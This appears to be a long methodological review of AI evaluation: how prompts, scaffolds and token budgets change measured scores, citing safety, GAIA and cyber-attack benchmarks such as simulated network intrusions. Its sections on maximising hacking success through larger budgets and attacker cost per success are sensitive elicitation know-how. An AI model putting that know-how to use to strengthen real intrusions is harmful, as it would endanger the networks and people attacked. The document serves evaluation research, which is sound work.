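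More reasoning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to prompt changes. Three of the most damaging changes still lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step, compared with 2.8 points when it didn't. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that grade a robot's progress from images, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to them.

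Strong models were therefore still sensitive to prompts, but their scores mostly varied by only a few points when the tester wrote clean prompts and scored the answers properly. Both of Brittlebench's commercial models are older than the GPT-6 models that AISI tested in December 2026, and answering short multiple-choice questions is very different from breaking into a network.

### Long agent tasks

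Evidence on agents is much thinner, but it suggests that a prompt's content matters more than its exact wording. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, scored 22.9% on a test that requires several rounds of tool use. Repeating the system prompt twice gave 23.6%, within the usual variation between runs. Adding instructions relevant to the task raised the score to 37.5%. By contrast, rewording the tool instructions for a forecasting agent in *KairosAgent* (2026) changed its accuracy by at most two points.

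*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) compares the two kinds of change in one experiment, using agents that simulate participants in psychology studies. Paraphrasing changed the agents' scores by at most 8.8 points, while changing the agents' design changed them by more than 32.

Wording can still greatly affect what an agent decides to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave some agents open-ended freedom instead of a task. In an education scenario, one model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The rewording tests used only ten runs per combination. These figures don't measure skill, but an agent that stops to ask for instructions, or refuses, will fail a capability test however skilled it is.

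Prompt wording could matter a little or a lot in a long task. A prompt of 200 tokens is a tiny part of a run that uses 400,000, and an agent can recover from a poor start as it sees the results of its commands. But an early decision to refuse or to follow a bad plan can determine the rest of the run. To settle the question, researchers would need to test a grid of prompts on long tasks with current frontier models, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from luck, which none of these experiments did.

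Until someone does, a tester with a limited number of agent runs should use most of them on prompts that differ in content, like the short and long prompts for the payroll task. Two or three paraphrases of each prompt would be enough to reveal an unusually large wording effect, and the tester could add more after finding such an effect.

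## Two preregistered studies that varied the scaffold

Testers have little theory for predicting which scaffold will suit a new model. Two researchers, working separately, each preregistered a comparison of several scaffolds on the same models and tasks and published the score in every cell. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safely models behave, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how well they carry out an assistant's tasks. Both studies are small elicitation grids, with three or four configurations per model, and they show what can happen when someone runs a preregistered grid.

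### Four configurations and four safety tests

Gringras tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations:

- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it, with no scaffold.
- ReAct: the model works in the loop described earlier, for up to five rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
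- Multi-agent: the model answers, a second copy criticises the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. All except the refusal benchmark are multiple choice.

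Gringras tested six models on 2,617 questions in four configurations, collecting 62,808 responses and excluding 2,696 of them. Of those excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy responses that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The October 2026 version of the study covers the remaining 60,112.

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. Gringras deliberately chose well-understood safety behaviours and did not test hacking or weapons knowledge. The results show how much a scaffold can change a measurement, but they can't be used to predict how much it would change a hacking score.

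### Small averages made of large effects

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under multi-agent and 68.6% under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The other two scaffolds each lowered it by about 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but Gringras had preregistered that a difference of less than two points would count as negligible. Both scaffolds passed this equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval for the effect to lie within two points of zero. Passing such a test supports a claim of "no meaningful difference", which a non-significant result alone cannot do.

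ReAct had little chance to change anything because it calls the model a second time only if the model uses a tool, and about three-quarters of the ReAct runs made no tool call. Agents that browse the web or run code could behave quite differently.

The pooled multi-agent result combines effects that cancel each other out. The table shows the percentage-point change from direct prompting, counting only questions with a valid response in both configurations.

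| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (stereotypes) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

On BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose text contains the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous questions. A critic looking for bias may push the model towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage gives the answer.

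Map-reduce also affected the models differently. On the same questions, the share of responses that resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average over the five models with valid sycophancy data barely changed, so anyone who read only the average would have concluded that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was more often sycophantic. Opus 4.6 included such details for 50% of the questions and Llama 4 for 26%. This fits the two models' scores moving in opposite directions, but the analysis was exploratory and can't show that the details caused the sycophancy.

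Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding that model reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, which is still highly significant, but the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. Small choices in the software could still favour Opus 4.6, and Gringras asks for a replication with software built using a different model.

### What map-reduce did to the questions

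Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from a quirk of the scaffold, in which the model usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in 75 of the original questions. Among the calls that answered sub-questions, at most five inputs at any position had them, so those calls were in effect answering open-ended questions. The final call received the options and had to fit the partial answers to them.

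To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every call and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, but not all of it.

Under METR's rules for capability tests, an evaluator who found this fault would treat it as a spurious failure and fix it. Whether to fix it in a safety test is less obvious. If companies deploy map-reduce scaffolds with the same fault, their users will get the less safe answers measured without the fix.

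The lost options led Gringras to run a separate experiment on answer format. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once without. Without options, the safety score was 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test from the previous section, accuracy was 9.2 points lower. On a set of factual questions about AI, the difference was one point and not significant.

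The top-scoring model also depended on the format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often on multiple-choice questions (57%, against 42% for Opus 4.6), and Opus 4.6 did so on open-ended ones (75%, against 60%). But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras presents them as differences in measurement rather than in the models' safety.

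The instructions inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in what the model was told to check. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than four points for each of the six models. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral. Equally aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six. A cell labelled "multi-agent" therefore tests only one set of instructions, and a declared grid needs to include their full text.

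### Whether one overall score would be reliable

Gringras also examined whether an average over all the scaffolds and benchmarks could tell safer models from less safe ones. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates this:

G = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance between the models' underlying averages. *E* is the variance from using these particular scaffolds and benchmarks instead of similar ones, plus chance. If *G* is close to 1, another selection of tests would rank the models in much the same order. If it is close to 0, the order depends mostly on which tests were selected.

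The estimate was G = 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. *V* was about 0.00069, which implies an *E* of about 0.0021. In standard deviations, the models' underlying averages differ by about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests adds an error of about 4.5 points. Most of this error came from models that did well on one benchmark and badly on another.

The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only five models, with Gemini left out for lack of sycophancy data. The estimate is also fragile, since dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58 and a different fitting method that can include Gemini gives 0.37. Based on these data, an overall score could be nearly worthless or very good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on one.

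Gringras proposes replacing the overall score with a Scaffold Safety Scorecard, which developers would include in their model cards. Its main part is an elicitation grid that has a row for each safety property and a column for each configuration, with every cell reported.

The scorecard also includes the "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine. It is 1 divided by the difference in safety rates, so map-reduce's 7.3-point drop gives 1/0.073, or about 14. On average, one additional response in every 14 was unsafe. The number depends on the mix of questions. For map-reduce it was 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, and on the refusal test the scaffold improved the score.

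A stamp records whether the testers preregistered the study, hid the configuration from whoever scored the responses, checked the scores with a second method and ran a specification curve. Gringras's specification curves show that the stamp would be more informative if it also gave the share of the registered plan that the testers carried out.

### A planned curve of 1,000 specifications and a published one of 18

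Each point on these specification curves compares one scaffold with direct prompting, and the points differ in how the analyst handled the responses. The curves therefore don't plot the four configurations in order of score, and they resemble the curves from psychology more than they resemble an elicitation grid.

Gringras registered a plan for about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, drawn from a list of 29 analysis choices, and 500 shuffled datasets for a test of the whole curve. The paper's primary curve has 18 specifications, covering every combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating responses from which the software couldn't extract an answer. An exploratory curve covers 384 specifications, which vary nine choices across five models. Gringras lists the reduction in specifications among the study's deviations from the plan and notes that counting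 significant results on the curve doesn't test the curve as a whole.

Both curves show a significant drop in safety with map-reduce, in all 18 primary specifications and in 233 of the 256 exploratory specifications that included it.

The multi-agent results are much less consistent. The headline result is a drop of 0.8 points, and 15 of the 18 primary specifications showed a significant effect, but the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications. A reader who saw only one of these results would think either that the critic does slight harm or that it usually helps.

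The two curves are not directly comparable, because the exploratory one uses five models instead of six and, according to the list of deviations, also includes questions with longer contexts. But the results by benchmark suggest why the sign is so unstable. The pooled effect combines a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ with a gain of 4.1 on TruthfulQA, so a modest change in the mix of responses could make it positive or negative. For this scaffold, the separate results for each benchmark are more informative than either curve.

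Even the primary curve depended on the formula used to calculate uncertainty, which it didn't vary. The original version used a standard formula that didn't account for the same questions recurring across models and configurations. After Gringras corrected this, 13 of the 54 comparisons changed from not significant to significant.

A specification curve also can't reveal errors outside the data it covers. In a side test of commercial agent software, which the curve didn't cover, one product scored 48 points higher than another on factual questions. Gringras read the raw responses and found that the scoring program had counted the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as a multiple-choice answer. Fixing the program cut the gap to 15 points.

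### Three scaffolds on an assistant's tasks

Starace's study is closer to a capability test. It uses GAIA, a set of questions that require an AI agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Each question has a short answer that a program can check. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next.

The five models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in ascending order of ability, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each ran in three scaffolds:

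- ReAct, in the standard version that comes with AISI's Inspect software.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role plans, another acts with tools, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough or needs more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

With three attempts per question, the design required 15 × 139 × 3 = 6,255 runs. The largest gap between two scaffolds was 28 percentage points on Level 2, where Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the questions under ReAct and 84% under Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace had predicted a gap of at least ten points for at least one model on Level 1, and the gap for Haiku 4.5 was well above that.

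The 28-point figure depends on how one treats runs that broke down. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished properly. Of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, 15 were incomplete, all involving Claude models. The main cause was a fault in how Anthropic's service reported failed web requests, which ended 314 runs. All 314 used one of the two scaffolds with a planner, because the ReAct scaffold used a different web tool.

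Starace's primary analysis counts every broken run as a wrong answer. Another analysis excludes the 314 runs with the web fault. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold in each analysis.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs count as wrong | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs count as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
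| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The fault had lowered the planning scaffolds' scores. For Opus 4.7, excluding the faulty runs doubled these scaffolds' lead over ReAct on Level 2 and nearly eliminated their deficit on Level 1.

Excluding the runs is reasonable, since a broken web request is little evidence of a model's ability. But it assumes that the lost runs would have gone about as well as the others. The fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long conversation, so it may have affected difficult questions more often.

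The published counts give bounds on the scores without that assumption. On Level 2, Opus 4.7 under Planner-Actor-Rater had 180 correct answers in 258 runs, with 43 runs lost to the fault. Without the fault, it would have scored between 70%, if all 43 runs had failed, and 86%, if all had succeeded. ReAct scored 56%, so the planning scaffold led by 14 to 31 points. On Level 1, planner-then-executor could have scored from 70% to 86%, against 83% for ReAct, so the data don't show which was better.

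### Unequal tools and the prediction about stronger models

The comparison with ReAct also mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace had registered the same tools for all three scaffolds, but the standard ReAct version kept its own set, which had a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Starace acknowledges this and identifies the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as the clean one.

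These are the Level 2 scores without the 314 faulty runs:

| Model | ReAct (different tools) | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

With equal tools, the gap for Opus 4.7 shrinks from 28 points to about one. Its low ReAct score may be due as much to the web browser as to the loop. The 28-point gap is still a real difference between two configurations a tester might well have used, but it doesn't measure how much the scaffold's structure contributes.

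Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for the three flagship models, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, than for Sonnet and Haiku. If that were true, testers could worry less about scaffolds as models improve. A statistical test showed clearly that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted way. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on Level 2, and Starace rejected the prediction.

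The results still contradict Starace's prediction as a general rule, but that finding depends heavily on Opus 4.7 and ReAct. Without the faulty runs, the average gap on Level 2 was 17 points for the flagships and 24 for Sonnet and Haiku. Between the two scaffolds with equal tools, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the order Starace had predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a gap of 11 points, doesn't fit that pattern. The study doesn't establish that scaffolds stop mattering for strong models or that they matter more.

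Small gaps in these tables also need care. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and chance alone produces one. Starace calls GPT-5.5 a borderline case because the interval for its gap narrowly excludes zero, but intervals for this kind of gap almost always exclude zero. When its best and worst scaffolds on Level 2 are compared directly (82% against 76%), the interval for the difference includes zero.

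To control costs, Starace turned off reasoning modes for all five models, although the registration had specified them on. Models that reason before acting may plan well enough on their own to gain less from a planning scaffold, so the gaps could be different with reasoning on, which is the setting most attackers would choose.

### No scaffold suits every model

In Starace's Level 2 results without the faulty runs, a different model leads under each scaffold: GPT-5.5 under ReAct, Opus 4.7 under Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini 3.1 Pro under planner-then-executor. Some of these leads are small enough to be luck, but two differences between scaffolds are too large for that. Haiku 4.5 did twice as well under Planner-Actor-Rater as under planner-then-executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points worse.

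Because scaffold and model interact in this way, a tester can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will also be the best for the next. Using only Planner-Actor-Rater would have understated Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 11 points, and using only planner-then-executor would have understated Haiku 4.5's by 26.

Research on coding agents suggests one source of these interactions. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) built software that connects any model to any command-line coding scaffold. They ran open models of about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Most developers of open coding models collect training data with the OpenHands scaffold. Claude Code and OpenCode include a separate planning phase, and mini-swe-agent is a bare loop of about 100 lines of code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

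| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned for coding agents | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, not fine-tuned for coding agents | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Here too, the ranking depends on the scaffold. SERA comes first under OpenHands, Nex-N1 under Claude Code and SWE-Lego under mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego comes last under OpenCode, behind even the models without the extra training.

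Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because a model trained on transcripts from one scaffold learns its conventions, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, and then struggles where the conventions differ. The table only partly supports this explanation. SWE-Lego's 8.4% is mainly a formatting failure, because OpenCode couldn't read the commands the model wrote. Without that score, SWE-Lego's results span 15 points, less than the 21 points for its base model, Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, which may have used more carefully tuned setups.

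If the explanation is right, the company that trained a model has an advantage over outside testers because it knows which scaffold the model learned in and could include that scaffold in a grid or leave it out. The effect may be weaker for leading commercial models, since METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, even with models from the companies that make those products.

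To find the most a model can do, a tester should therefore try at least two scaffolds with different structures on every new model, and check whether a formatting failure caused any very low score before accepting it. If the developer will disclose the scaffold it used in training, the tester should include that one.

### What preregistration achieved in practice

Preregistration made failed predictions visible in both studies. Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and confirmed only one, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. TruthfulQA was meant as a control that no scaffold would affect, but it had the largest drop in the study. Starace predicted that planning first would help on questions with attached files. One of ten comparisons supported this, and none did after the faulty runs were excluded. In an earlier post about the safety study, *I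 Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras credits preregistration with keeping the story from being quietly rearranged after the results came in.

Gringras also returned to the registered plan to correct how refusals were scored. The plan had named a language model as the judge, but an early version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. Under the keyword method, the parts of a split-up request seemed to leak harmful information in 39.3% of cases. With the registered judge, the figure was 4.4%. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

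But neither researcher ran the grid exactly as registered. Gringras's first sycophancy test turned out to consist of factual questions about AI, so Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the originals as a control. A configuration error also limited the scaffolds' output to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Starace changed the tools and the reasoning setting, and never made a planned submission to GAIA's secret test set, which would have shown whether the models had memorised the public answers. Both researchers reported these changes by comparing what they had done with a public plan.

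Some of Gringras's results changed between the post and the October version, even though the study was preregistered. The post reported that BBQ scores were 16.2 points higher without answer options, but the October version puts the difference at 4.8. The estimate of G rose from 0.000 to 0.251, while the map-reduce effect stayed at 7.3 points. The post also described the format finding as validated by a separately preregistered experiment that had passed all 18 tests. The October version calls the same experiment exploratory, with a design that Gringras had frozen but not registered, and gives no overall pass count.

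Most of these problems were mistakes in software and data that no plan could have ruled out. Researchers found them by reading transcripts, tracing what reached the model and rescoring responses. A registration can still limit later disputes. Besides the rule for crashed runs, it could list the tools in each cell and commit the tester to checking the logs of a short trial against that list before the main runs.

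Publishing every cell helped readers as much as registering the plan did. Because Starace reported counts of successes and failures for all 30 cells, anyone can work out that the gap for Opus 4.7, measured at 28 points, is at least 14 points, and that it nearly disappears when the scaffolds have equal tools. If Starace had registered only ReAct as a fixed protocol and followed the plan perfectly, the published result would have been 56%, and readers would not have known that the same model could reach 84%.

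## Scores as a function of the token budget

One long run gives the result for its own token budget and for every smaller one, if the tester records how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. This works because every run of ten million tokens begins with a run of one million. Comparing scaffolds takes more work, because the tester has to run the model in each one.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study by AISI researchers, measures how much small token budgets understate what models can do. It covers 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. Six of the models took five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each made ten runs per task, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of 23,880 runs. The other two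 benchmarks test hacking. For these, the researchers reused results that AISI had already collected, with five runs per task from ten models on one benchmark and five models on the other.

An agent needs some help to make use of a large budget. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, a method called context compaction. In the main experiment, the model could also submit up to 999 answers per run instead of the usual one. After each answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine that answer or try another approach. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. All six models worked in the same simple ReAct loop. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the methods plain and treat their scores as a lower bound on what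 more elaborate elicitation could reach.

### How one long run covers every smaller budget

For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be 1 if any of the model's answers was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all runs, plotted against *t*, is the cumulative success curve. Here is an invented example with five hacking tasks, one run per task and a limit of ten million tokens:

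| Task | Tokens used when solved | Budget of 200,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| B | 600,000 | – | solved | solved | solved |
| C | 2.2 million | – | – | solved | solved |
| D | 7 million | – | – | – | solved |
| E | never | – | – | – | – |
| **Score** | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The five runs use about 20 million tokens, half of them on task E, which the model never solves. Testing the three smaller budgets separately would use another 14 million tokens and give the same scores, apart from random variation. Testing four options for one choice in an elicitation grid normally takes four times as many runs, but here the runs at the largest budget also provide the scores for the three smaller ones.

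Using one long run to estimate scores at smaller budgets can fail if the agent knows its budget. An agent with a limit of one million tokens may skip its checks and submit early, while one with ten million may explore for the first two million before it tries anything. The long run would then understate what the model can do with one million. Compaction doesn't cause this problem in the AISI study, because it starts at 130,000 tokens whatever the limit. A tester who tells agents their budget can rerun a sample of tasks with a smaller budget and compare the results with the curve.

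### Where more tokens helped

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the token budget typical of published tests with its score at their own, larger limit. Some published tests limit time or the number of turns instead of tokens, so the typical budgets are partly estimates. Where a typical budget was a range, the table uses the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
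|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

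The gains on the first two benchmarks varied between models by nearly as much as the average gains, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their typical budgets are already large, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%.

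On HealthBench, by contrast, increasing the token budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect on scores. All six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little where it gets weak feedback or none.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. They called remaining growth weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is about 0.3 points for a doubling. By this rule, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the suite of short hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while those of later models mostly kept rising.

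Each TerminalBench curve combines 430 runs, and the rule counts it as rising after only two late successes. This is how all six models could be classed as still improving on TerminalBench even though the extra budget added only 1.3 points.

A flat curve can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability after little progress, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

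### Newer models lose more under a cap

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench, but were more efficient on only four. The extra tasks they solved were often the harder ones, so a small budget tends to understate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

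Scores depend on the token budget partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one with the time a skilled person would take. This minimum rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely around this trend. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate the newest models from the rest.

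The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI's published time horizons for hacking (see the section on fixed protocols) use a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite AISI described earlier in 2026 takes an expert only 12 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the trend is exponential, that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

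This weakens the case for tracking progress with a fixed token cap, because AISI's own data now show that the cap understates hacking ability by a larger proportion for some models than for others. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

The evidence that larger token budgets raise scores is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.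 That would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, enough to move an unchanged model across a capability threshold.

AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. Under the 50-million-token limit, each run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but repeating many tasks several times made the testing expensive.

Irregular also proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is the most economical budget per attempt for an attacker, but a tester who stops there would miss any task that only a longer run can solve.

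Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on two simulated networks. One was The Last Ones, where stealing data from a protected database takes 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The increase required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI reported an average of 16 in later tests with up to 100 million.

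Progress was still partly visible at a fixed budget. At ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But AISI found that no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a ten-million cap, every model's completion rate would have been zero, including that of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in three of ten attempts with a larger budget.

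A curve of scores against token budget is often least reliable at the largest budgets. AISI ran some of the older models 15 times up to ten million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. If the five longer runs went unusually well or badly, the curve would bend at ten million for that reason alone. Published curves should therefore show the number of runs behind each part.

### The budget as an axis

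Token budgets, unlike prompts and scaffolds, have a natural order. Anyone with a budget of ten million tokens can also stop after one million, so the best achievable score never falls as the budget grows. A grid should therefore give each combination of prompt and scaffold its own curve of score against budget, so that three prompts and two scaffolds produce six curves instead of a large set of separate scores.

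Averaging scores over budgets discards their order and makes the result easy to manipulate. In the five-task example, the average over the four budgets is 50%. If a developer adds budgets of 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at which the model solves nothing, the average drops to 33%. Adding the same budgets to the curve puts two points at zero on the left and leaves the rest unchanged.

The score curves of two methods can also cross, which testing at a single budget would hide. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a whole budget on one long run with splitting it among ten shorter, independent runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting was better from about 219,000 tokens upwards, and at five million it raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, splitting only became better somewhere between five and ten million tokens. On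 FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 still did worse with a split budget at the ten-million limit. McFadyen and colleagues made these comparisons without new runs, by cutting the existing ones short to see what ten smaller budgets would have achieved.

However, the same token budget can cost much more with one model than with another. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, an AISI network test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about 70 times the $1.19 it cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A second axis in dollars, at prices on a stated date, would make the curves comparable for attackers with different amounts of money.

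The curve should also show where the tester stopped. If the curve is still rising at that point, the last score is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve new tasks. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for published scores on these seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit.

### What correctness feedback does to a score

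In half of the runs in the main experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other half, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved." On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points to the score with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

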